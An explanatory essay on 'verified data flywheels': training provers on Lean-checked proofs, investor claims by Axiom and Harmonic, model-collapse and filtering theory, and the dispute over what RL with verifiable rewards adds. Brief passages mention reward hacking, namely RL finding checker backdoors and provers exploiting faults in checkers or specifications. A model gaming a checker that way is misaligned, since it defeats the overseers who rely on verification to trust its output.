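# Flywheels of verified data: can formal proofs and verified code feed a self-improving AI training loop?

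## The claim that verified data compounds

A data flywheel is a loop in which a model's use or output yields data that improves the model, which then yields more or better data. Usually a person has to judge which outputs were good, but in formal mathematics and software verification a program can do much of the judging. People or models write statements and proofs as code in a program called a proof assistant, which checks every step of each proof. Several companies and their investors argue that proofs that pass this check can go back into training, that the improved model will then prove more and harder statements, and that the cycle can repeat with very little human labor. If they are right, AI systems could keep improving at mathematics and verified software long after the human-written data runs out.

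### What a proof assistant does

Most AI work on formal proof uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for verifying software, and thousands of mathematicians later adopted it. The current version, Lean 4, came out officially in September 2023.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, the label a programming language uses for the sort of value an expression has. A proof is a value of that type. Tudor Achim, who co-founded the startup Harmonic, explained the idea in a 2024 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...* A theorem is like a function whose inputs are the assumptions and whose output is the conclusion, so anyone who writes such a function and gets it to compile has shown that the conclusion follows. Here is a small case, adapted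 from a talk by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line defines a number n as odd if some k exists with n = 2k + 1. The other line names a theorem, states it (`IsOdd 3`), and proves it after `:=`. The proof gives 1 as the value of k and has Lean check that 3 equals 2 × 1 + 1. If the 1 is changed to a 2, Lean rejects the proof, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The part before `:=` is a formal statement, which can exist for years without a proof.

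`decide` is a tactic, a program that builds part of a proof. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, and a language model may write nonsense, so Lean sends every finished proof through the kernel, the small core program that checks whether a proof is valid. Users have to trust the kernel and little else. Lean has several independently written kernels, and anyone can export a proof and check it with another one.

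Most proofs build on earlier results. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and a new proof can import any theorem in it. In March 2026 de Moura counted more than 200,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. A later talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the count above 270,000, in about 2.2 million lines of code.

### Programs that carry a proof

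Because Lean is also a programming language, a theorem can be about a program:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_spec (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by unfold double; omega
```

The definition is the program. The theorem states its specification, a formal description of what the program must do. The proof comes after `by`, where `unfold` replaces the name `double` with its definition and `omega` does the arithmetic. The theorem covers every natural number, whereas a test would try `double` on only a few. Verified code is a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

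Specifications for real software take more thought. One approach is to write a slow, simple program and use it as the specification. De Moura gave an AI model a three-line function on trees and asked for an optimized version with a proof that the two always agree, and the model produced 70 lines of code and proof. In a larger case from early 2026, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. It then proved that decompressing what the library has compressed gives back the original, at every compression level, for any data under a gigabyte. But a proof covers only what its specification covers. This theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Nobody suggests the model cheated in this way, and the Lean version also passed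 zlib's test suite.

Checking a proof takes less work than writing one because the kernel is given the whole proof and only has to confirm that each step correctly applies a fixed rule. The writer has to find the steps. Achim contrasted this search with the board game Go, where a player picks from a limited set of points, while in mathematics the next step can be almost any expression. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement, so there is no general shortcut around the search. Writing proofs in Lean also takes people a lot of work. One 50-page paper, on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, took roughly 20,000 lines of Lean, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of an online Lean tutorial.

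Verification still takes time and computing power at the scale that training needs. Axiom Math, the startup most closely tied to the flywheel claim, found Lean so slow that it built its own checking service. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) reported in *Releasing AXLE* that the service had already handled millions of requests inside the company, some of them for training its models.

### One turn of the loop

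The basic recipe is expert iteration: repeated cycles of sampling solutions, keeping those that pass the check, and training on them.

A cycle starts with a stock of formal statements. People may have written them, a model may have translated them from textbooks and competition problems (autoformalization), or a model may have made them up. A prover, a model trained to write formal proofs, then attempts each one many times. Say there are 10,000 statements and 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 candidate proofs, most of them wrong. Lean checks them all. Suppose that for 4,000 statements at least one attempt passes, which researchers would report as a pass@32 of 40 percent. The developers discard the failures, add the accepted proofs to the training set and train the prover on it. In the next cycle, the new prover tries the 6,000 statements the old one failed to prove, along with some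 new ones.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran a loop of this kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the company produced formal statements in bulk, had Lean check the proofs, and trained its prover on the ones that passed, with no hand labeling. In one common variation, reinforcement learning from a checker, the verdict on each attempt serves as a reward, so failed attempts can also shape the update. In another, self-play, one model, or one role of a model, writes the problems and another solves them.

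Lean only shows whether a proof is correct. Achim said that it gives no sign of whether a failed attempt was getting close or whether the model is getting smarter, and that many scientific problems remained open for that reason. If all 32 attempts at a statement fail, the statement may be too hard or it may be false, and Lean's output doesn't distinguish the two. A cycle produces nothing to train on if it starts from statements far beyond the prover, and if it starts from easy ones, it produces plenty of proofs of things the prover could already do. The loop therefore depends heavily on the source of its statements, which has to be something other than the checker.

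### The claim as its makers put it

The boldest version of this claim comes from an investor, Matt Kraning, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures. On March 12, 2026, he announced that the firm was leading a $200 million investment in Axiom at a valuation of $1.6 billion and that he was joining the board. In Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), he credited Axiom with a "verified data flywheel" and wrote that the company had generated many orders of magnitude more formally verified data than all human sources combined. This data can go straight back into training because a deterministic checker has passed it. Ordinary AI-generated text needs filtering first to avoid model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity in models that train repeatedly on unfiltered model output. Kraning concluded that Axiom has "a recursive self-improvement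 loop gated only by compute".

That announcement comes from someone with a large stake in the company's success. It gives no figures for the data and no measurements from one cycle to the next. It also describes the flywheel as impossible for any other AI system to replicate, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that DeepSeek has run the same sort of loop.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" means more than the loop requires. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that designs better machines, and the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2008 for an AI that improves the machinery behind its own intelligence. Weng writes that it may now mean a model that rewrites its own weights or, more broadly, one that improves the training pipeline that produces its successor. In expert iteration, the model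 supplies training examples while the procedure stays as people designed it. This narrower kind of feedback could work very well even if the broader kind never starts.

Carina Hong, Axiom's founder and chief executive, talks more about accumulation than about clean data. "Verification to me is about scaling brilliance, compounding brilliance," she said in Latent Space's 2026 podcast *Scaling Past Informal AI*. The hosts took this to mean that once Lean has accepted a machine's proof, the proof is about as good as a human one. On their reading, a trusted training set can therefore grow in a way that a pile of unchecked answers can't, and all later training and proving can build on it. In a statement on the March funding round, reproduced in Chowdhry's *Axiom*, Hong described recursive self-improvement as already in sight.

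In an interview with Thought Economics, Hong also described the system that is supposed to do this: a prover, a "conjecturer" that proposes new statements for the prover to attempt, a knowledge base of what mathematicians already know, and autoformalization to connect the three. The conjecturer and the prover form a self-play loop. According to the AXLE post on Axiom's site, the checker helps train the company's models. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, offers a large library of algebraic geometry definitions and theorems that people and AI agents can import into new proofs.

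Harmonic's founders made much the same case two years before Menlo did. Achim started the company with Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that investors valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion by January 2026. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Achim called synthetic data "the fuel for the model". He also argued, as Menlo does not, that a system can keep getting better at mathematics as long as someone keeps adding compute, because there is always a harder theorem. Programs that play Go also improve by playing against themselves, but a game like Go has an optimal strategy, and a program that reaches it can't improve further. Tenev argued that text from the internet is running out and that its quality limits how clever a model trained on it can become, so a model that is to surpass human mathematicians will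 have to make most of its own data.

The argument is also commercial. In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, Hong pointed out to an early investor that data about chips and industrial software costs money, while mathematics is more or less free. If skill at mathematical proof transfers to verifying hardware and software, a company can train on mathematics and sell hardware and software verification. Menlo reported early signs of this. Harmonic also extended its Aristotle model from mathematical proofs to software and chip design in October 2026, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

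Together, these points make a serious argument. Human data is finite and model-written data is unreliable, but a proof checker removes the unreliability with little compute. Mathematics never runs out of problems, and the resulting skill is useful elsewhere. On this argument, the remaining constraints are electricity and chips. But even its proponents hedge it. Asked what sets the pace, Achim said energy and compute, then corrected himself to say that there are many rate-limiting steps but no fundamental constraint. Tenev named one such step, the gaps in Mathlib, which had very little geometry at the time.

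### A library and a training set

Hong's word "compounding" covers two processes, and they can succeed or fail separately.

One way verified data can compound is through a growing library of theorems. Once someone proves a theorem, every later proof can import it without anyone rechecking the work. This helps even if no model changes. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and selecting theorems worth keeping, which it then uses as lemmas in later searches. The same theorems also helped a language model when they were added to its prompt. On a much larger scale, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes work by Resolution, an AI safety startup. In about a week, and for an estimated $135,000 in model usage, its agents wrote some 600,000 lines of Lean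 formalizing a deep theorem of geometry called the resolution of singularities. The team then used that library to extend parts of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

The other process changes the model's weights by training it on accepted proofs, which can be useful even if nobody ever imports them. A second, quite different proof of a known theorem may be a good training example even though it adds nothing to a library. A model may also learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated statement, though in a library that statement would be a nuisance because it carries the name of a theorem it doesn't express. Libraries also need to be tidy, which no kernel enforces. In Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write, other AI systems review each contribution for coherence, reuse and compatibility with Mathlib, under rules that people draw up.

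The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. A company that publishes an enormous formal library has shown that its system can produce one, but not that training on the library improved the system. Likewise, a prover that improves after training may not have benefited from imports. In De Moura's version of the flywheel, which involves both mechanisms, better proof automation makes proofs more compact, compact proofs make better training data, better AI attracts more users, and the users write more libraries. That loop includes people, whereas Menlo's version relies on compute instead.

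### Four links

For the training loop to do what Menlo describes, four things have to be true.

1. The outputs that the checker accepts are sound.
2. Training on them improves the model.
3. The improved model produces data that is new and harder.
4. The gains from each cycle do not shrink to nothing.

The kernel mostly secures soundness, but it checks only that a proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement says what anyone intended. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, notes that Lean will accept translated statements that have lost a hypothesis, or that hold only because their assumptions can never be met. On a set of competition problems, an existing translation model produced a version that both compiled and kept the meaning for 42 percent of them, given four tries each. Zhang's system reached 73 percent. Google DeepMind warns visitors to *Formal Papers*, its collection of research papers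 in Lean, that the kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify the statements. The same problem arises in software. A customer using Harmonic's *Aristotle* can describe a property of some code in plain English, and the AI writes both the theorem and the proof. Training adds another hazard, which de Moura illustrated with the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that reinforcement learning is extremely good at finding any backdoor that yields a certificate without a proof.

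A correct proof may still teach the model little. In expert iteration, the model trains on accepted proofs that it wrote itself, so it could already produce each one at least once in 32 tries. Training may well make those successes reliable. It is less clear whether training also lets the model prove theorems it could not have proved in any number of tries, and experiments have given conflicting results. Even the enthusiastic Latent Space hosts conceded in a footnote that a model's own proof might be slightly less useful to it than a human's, because it resembles what the model already writes.

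Producing harder data requires a way to measure difficulty. Tenev proposed counting the lines of Lean that a solution takes, and described a model that learns to break big problems into smaller ones, solves those, and works its way up. But line counts are unreliable. De Moura showed that a single call to a newer tactic, `grind`, could replace a 40-line proof, though the theorem was no easier than before. Hong told Madrona that Axiom's prover had verified part of a circuit too large for the industry's standard tools with a proof of a few hundred lines, while most of its competition proofs ran to thousands. Novelty is also a problem, because a model can produce endless true statements by repeatedly adding 1 to both sides of an equation. Hong has called conjecturing an open research problem, because a proof can be checked but a machine has no comparable way to tell whether a statement was worth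 proposing.

Whether the gains last depends on the growth ratio, which is the number of useful new verified items in one cycle divided by the number in the cycle before. If a loop yields 10,000 useful proofs, then 8,000, then 6,400, its ratio is 0.8, and if the ratio stays there, the total never passes 50,000 however many cycles are run. Each cycle yields more than the last only when the ratio is above 1. If it stays below 1, the yield shrinks toward zero, and extra compute helps only if it raises the ratio. So "gated only by compute" amounts to a prediction that the ratio will stay at 1 or above for as long as the money lasts. *Artificial Intelligence*, which is generally favorable to this line of work, says that how far the loop runs before returns level off "is not yet known".

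### Too little formal code

People are willing to bet on the loop partly because there is so little other data. Hong estimates that there is orders of magnitude less Lean code than Python. Mathlib, the best of the Lean code, isn't ideal for training. Its contributors aim for general theorems and compact proofs, and Achim thought it was such a poor guide to solving problems that a company in Harmonic's position had to generate almost all its own data. Ganesh (2026) points out in *AIProver* that matched pairs of ordinary and formal mathematics, which a translation model needs, are also scarce.

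Verified software is in the same position. Models still struggle with the languages that support it, largely because so few people have written verified programs for them to learn from, according to *Formal Disco* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute. Menlo Ventures estimated that verification traditionally required 20 lines of proof for every line of code, and the work took specialists with doctorates, so hardly anyone did it outside places like NASA and Amazon's cloud business.

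AI companies cause some of this scarcity themselves. *Hidden Theorems (2026)*, an essay on formal training data, argues that companies like Axiom and Harmonic are ignoring decades of proofs in older systems such as Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2, including proofs about compilers and operating-system kernels. This criticism is fair, particularly for software, since Mathlib contains little on it. But somebody would have to translate those proofs into Lean before a Lean prover could import them.

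Hong calls translation into Lean a chicken-and-egg problem. Models formalize badly because they have been trained on so little Lean, and nobody can use them to produce more training data until they formalize tolerably well. A loop that makes its own data is an obvious way out, provided that somebody can first get a model good enough to start it.

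## Theory: what a correct checker adds to a training loop

If a prover is good enough to start the loop, how long it keeps improving is partly a mathematical question, which researchers have studied in settings simple enough to analyze. They found that a good filter prevents the decay that comes from training on raw model output. Their results are much less encouraging about what repeated filtering can add.

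### Training on unfiltered output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from data that the previous one produced. They divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

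The main cause is sampling. If a model writes an unusual proof once in 10,000 attempts and the next training set holds 1,000 samples, the set will probably not include that proof, so the next model won't be trained on it. In the simplest version of the argument, each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training set, so an output that drops out can never return, and after enough generations only one output is left. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for bell curves. If each generation fits a mean and a variance to a fixed number of samples from the last one, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Models also go wrong when they are too simple to represent the data or when training doesn't find the best fit.

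The team tested this on language with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on real Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on model-written text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. The damage was minor when the team mixed a random tenth of the original data into each generation's training set.

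These results assume that nobody filters the data, and the most severe ones also assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Neither assumption holds in a prover's training loop, because Lean rejects failed proofs and the developers add the accepted ones to their existing data.

### How good the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtering rescues a model that learns from generated data. In their setting, a generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a fraction p of the labels wrong. A filter keeps each correctly labeled example with probability φ and each wrongly labeled one with probability ψ, and a new model learns from whatever remains. They proved that everything depends on a threshold:

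```text
p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)
```

The new model matches the best possible classifier if p is below p* and gets everything backwards if p is above it. This is because correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the kept examples when (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to p < p*. Without a filter, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 0.5. A filter that keeps all the correct labels and a quarter of the wrong ones raises it to 0.8. With a perfect filter, ψ is zero and the threshold is 1, so the new model still learns the right answer even if the generator is wrong nearly all the time.

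With a correct checker, a prover that fails 99 times out of 100 can still supply a clean training set. This is probably the best theoretical support for the flywheel.

The proof assumes simple data (such as two overlapping Gaussian clouds), linear classifiers and unlimited examples, but the pattern also held in more complex experiments. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. For 60 percent of the matrices, at least one of its 50 candidate answers was within 1 percent of the truth, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19 percent. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. In a second experiment, on news summaries, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the older Llama 2 but was only about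 as good as random choice at selecting training examples for it. A model can be good at a task without being a good filter for it, which makes a checker like Lean more valuable.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal for formal proof. The first is that the filter judges each example independently, so its mistakes are scattered. But a prover that finds a fault in a checker or specification can exploit it thousands of times. The second is that questions come from the true distribution in unlimited supply, so the filter judges only generated answers, as Lean does. Llama 2 even improved by selecting among its own summaries, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the new articles it was summarizing.

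### A filter with a bias

A single round of filtering can help even if the filter is somewhat wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens after many rounds, using linear regression, where the aim is to estimate unknown coefficients from noisy data. The verifier has its own approximate coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what those coefficients predict. The verifier's bias is the distance between its coefficients and the true ones. In each round, the model generates data, the verifier filters it, and the model refits its coefficients to what is left.

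In the first round, filtering removes noise but pulls the estimate toward the verifier's version of the truth. The model improves if the noise removal has the larger effect. Over many rounds, with more accepted data each time, the estimate converges on the verifier's version. With an unbiased verifier, the model therefore converges on the truth. With a small bias, early gains level off or reverse, and a large bias makes the model worse than it was at the start. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence to the same estimate. Even with a perfect verifier, the model needs many rounds, however much data each round contains.

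The team saw the same early gains and leveling off with images. A generator that started from 500 handwritten digits trained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images chose that tenth. The generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. So the loop recovered information that was already in the verifier. The gains stopped partly because the verifier rejected too many of the kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to draw.

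Lean checks the validity of proofs with almost no bias, but the proofs it accepts are an uneven sample of mathematics, with many proofs of easy statements and few or none of hard ones. Lean also differs more fundamentally from the verifier in the regression model, which already contains a rough copy of everything the model needs to learn. Lean contains only rules of inference and whatever library is loaded. A prover that converged on these would never submit an invalid proof, but it would still be far from able to prove any statement it was given.

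The amount of data per round matters too. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that models trained on the same amount of filtered data each round improved and then got worse, while models trained on growing amounts usually improved more steadily. The filter was a learned reward model, so its errors may have contributed to the decline.

### Filtering as a formula

Take one formal statement x. Write old(y | x) for the probability that the prover answers it with y, and s(x) for the total probability of all the answers that Lean accepts. That total is the prover's success rate on the statement. If training reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, the new distribution is:

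```text
new(y | x) = old(y | x) / s(x)    if Lean accepts y
new(y | x) = 0                    if Lean rejects y
```

This is the old distribution restricted to accepted answers and rescaled to add up to 1. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive it as the limit of reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward, as the penalty for moving away from the original model goes to zero. Here is a toy case, with a prover that succeeds 1 percent of the time:

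| Answer | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short valid proof | 0.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Long valid proof | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Valid proof the prover never writes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All invalid answers | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The first round helps a great deal. The second changes nothing, because Lean already accepts everything the prover writes, so s(x) is 1 and the update divides by 1. The odds between the two known proofs stay at nine to one throughout. The third proof's probability stays at zero because dividing zero by s(x) still gives zero.

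Language models almost never give a possible text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how many attempts the developers can run. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a success rate of 1 percent and 64 attempts, that chance is about 47 percent, so a batch of 10,000 such statements would yield proofs of about 4,700 in one cycle. If the success rate is one in a million, 64 attempts succeed about 0.006 percent of the time, and the same batch would more likely than not yield nothing. A very low rate is also hard to tell from zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.04 percent.

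Sampling also brings back a mild form of model collapse. In the toy case, the long proof has only a 6 percent chance of appearing in 64 attempts, so the training set will usually contain just the short one. The prover may then lose the ability to produce the long proof, even though it is correct. A perfect checker doesn't prevent this, because it only removes wrong proofs.

The formula is too pessimistic in treating every statement separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to prove one theorem can raise the success rate on another. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed this in Lean. They ran a DeepSeek prover once through 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 7,707 without training along the way, 7,860 when trained during the run with a standard reinforcement learning method, and 8,065 with their best one.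 Each statement came up only once, so the extra proofs had to come from what the prover had learned on other statements.

Lasting gains therefore require that kind of generalization, along with a supply of new problems for it to work on. The checker supplies neither.

### The gap between generating and verifying

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much filtering helps with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and 55 percent of the answers that survive the filter are right, the gap is 15 points. A new model trained only to imitate the surviving answers can gain about that much, minus any accuracy lost through imperfect imitation.

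In the main experiments, the models judged their own answers. On grade-school math problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from round to round, while the share solved at least once in many attempts fell. There was practically no gap on trivia questions, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Checking a finished grid in a small sudoku puzzle is easy in principle, but only the largest models could do it well enough to benefit. One of them solved 9 percent of the puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 percentage points.

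Lean removes the sudoku difficulty because the prover no longer has to check its own proofs. If the prover gets a statement right 1 percent of the time, the gap between its accuracy before and after filtering is 99 points, the largest possible at that success rate. Once training has closed that gap, filtering more proofs of the same statement adds nothing. An exact checker makes the first rounds of training far more productive, but only new statements can keep the gap open.

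Song and colleagues also found that larger models had more to gain. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power spent on the original training. They conjecture that this share grows linearly with the logarithm of that computing power, so each equal increase in the share would require multiplying the computing power by the same factor.

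### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

The evidence from He and colleagues shows that training can help with other problems, but not whether a prover gains new abilities or just uses its old ones more reliably. Most research on this question is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for ordinary math answers and computer code, where the checker is often an answer key or a set of tests.

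*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the sceptical case prominent. It compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

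A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so the team read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound derivation for most of them. Guessing is hardly a concern in Lean, where He and colleagues found the same pattern. The standard method helped when the prover had up to 16 attempts, but the original prover did better at the largest budgets, which went up to 512. They traced this to the training, which reinforced proofs that were already likely and almost never the rare ones. Giving a higher reward for rare correct proofs largely fixed the problem, though it slightly reduced success on the first one or two attempts. So at least some of the narrowing comes from the training method and could be avoided.

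Wu and colleagues counted the problems that models gained or lost the ability to solve after training, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per problem. One trained model solved 48 problems that the original version had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Both versions solved another 2,388. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12 to 96 percent, but both versions solved every problem when allowed 2,048 attempts.

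In reply, several researchers accept these losses but dispute what they mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Losses on other problems, which the paper attributes to overtraining, increasingly hid these gains in the average. Some of the gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts. A second experiment is more convincing because restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

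Training conditions seem to matter more than the algorithm. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled everything its models learned, from the start of training. It found real gains at 128 attempts only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but within reach. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches a similar view and calls the dispute "fundamental and unresolved".

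Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by getting better at the small steps it can already do. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. A prover that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it completes the proof about once in three attempts. For a 40-step proof, the original success rate is below one in a trillion, so no practical number of attempts would have found the proof, even though a sceptic could fairly say that the prover could already do every step.

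It is still unclear whether models learn to combine skills in this way. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after training on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers went on to handle longer lists and new solution structures. Yet in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains only if it had already seen some two-part examples, and otherwise brought no improvement. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual math skills but near-zero accuracy on most problems that required a new strategy. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution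 of final outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

On balance, current methods mostly make a model's existing abilities more reliable, and they extend those abilities when the problems are slightly too hard for the model. These experiments used fairly small models, many with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule out larger effects in frontier models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that developers should treat keeping rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate jobs, since a single reward for correct answers mainly strengthens the reliable ones.

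A flywheel can benefit somewhat from better reliability alone. If a model goes from proving a statement once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100, that statement becomes a source of training data, whether or not the ability counts as new. But a loop that runs for many cycles also needs the model to prove statements it couldn't prove before, without losing several old solutions for each new one.

### The growth ratio

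The growth ratio r is Nₜ₊₁ / Nₜ, where Nₜ is the number of useful new verified items in cycle t. This ratio can change from cycle to cycle. If it is constant, the total over all cycles approaches N₁ / (1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is above 1.

In toy case A, r = 0.8 and the first cycle yields 100,000 items, so the total can never exceed 100,000 / 0.2 = 500,000. The first ten cycles produce 89 percent of that limit.

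In **toy case B**, r = 1.1. The first cycle again yields 100,000 items, but each later cycle yields 10 percent more than the last. Output per cycle doubles in about seven cycles, since 1.1^7 is about 1.95.

Small changes can turn one case into the other. Suppose each useful proof leads to five new statements, the prover proves 40 percent of them, and half of those proofs are useful. The ratio is 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. If the prover improves and proves 44 percent, the ratio rises to 1.1. If it still proves 40 percent but only 40 percent of the proofs are useful, because the statements have become repetitive, the ratio falls to 0.8. An exact checker guarantees that the proofs are valid, but it doesn't directly affect how many new statements each proof leads to or how many proofs are useful.

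When the ratio is above 1, the loop also needs more attempts every cycle. In Case B, the number grows by 10 percent per cycle even if the statements never get harder. If they do get harder, and the typical success rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the average number of attempts needed for a first proof rises from 100 to 1,000. Menlo's phrase "gated only by compute" could be true even of a loop in which each new proof takes ten times as much compute as one from the previous generation.

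Nor does a growing supply of data mean growing gains. Suppose a prover's score on some test rises by 5 points every time its total training data doubles, so that ability follows the logarithm of data. The two toy cases then look like this:

| Cycle | A: new items | A: points gained | B: new items | B: points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 | 4.2 | 110,000 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 0.2 | 236,000 | 1.2 |
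| 20 | 1,400 | 0.02 | 612,000 | 0.8 |

In case B, the twentieth cycle produces more than five times as much data as the second but adds less than a sixth as many points. Because the gain is logarithmic, it depends on the percentage by which the stock of data grows. The second cycle's 110,000 new items more than double a stock of 100,000, while the twentieth cycle's 612,000 add only 12 percent to a stock of 5.1 million. The gain per cycle settles at about 0.7 points, as long as each cycle produces 10 percent more data than the last. In case A, the prover gains about 12 points after the first cycle and then effectively stops improving.

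Late points could be worth more than early ones if they bring proofs nobody else can find. But the ratio r depends on the prover's ability. When new statements get harder faster than the prover improves, fewer attempts succeed and r falls, so a loop can begin like case B and end like case A. Theory doesn't predict when that happens, which is why the plateaus measured in real provers matter so much.

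## Experiments with mathematical proofs

Provers have improved greatly since 2020, and many of the best have trained on their own accepted proofs. Their scores alone don't show how much repeating the cycle contributed, because a new prover often also starts from a better language model, trains on more problems from human sources, and gets more attempts or better tools during testing. The most informative experiments hold some of these factors fixed, and a few run long enough to show where the gains level off.

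Most of these experiments use the same few benchmarks. miniF2F consists of high-school competition problems, half of which (244) are used for testing. ProofNet has college-level problems, and PutnamBench has more than 600 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Most scores are pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, so they are comparable only if k is similar.

### Early expert iteration

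OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, was one of the first language models to write formal proofs. It suggested proof steps for a search program to try, and it needed a large collection of human-written proofs to learn from. In 2022, OpenAI researchers tried to get around the shortage of such proofs by running expert iteration on extra statements without proofs, some of them from a hand-written generator. The statements ranged from easy to hard, so proofs of the easier ones prepared the model for the harder ones, and it eventually did better on competition problems too. The researchers saw this range of statements as a substitute for the opponent in self-play, which improves along with the player.

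The improved GPT-f solved 36.6 percent of miniF2F, according to a comparison in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The training cycles produced the new proofs, but people had to supply a stock of problems with the right spread of difficulty.

The starting model can matter more than the details of the training. *Lean-STaR* (2024) compared ordinary expert iteration with a version in which the model writes a thought in plain language before each tactic. Starting from InternLM-base, ordinary expert iteration reached 30.7 percent and the version with thoughts reached 34.0 percent. Starting from the stronger InternLM-plus, they reached 43.0 and 45.4 percent. The stronger starting model added more than 11 points with either method, while the thoughts added two or three.

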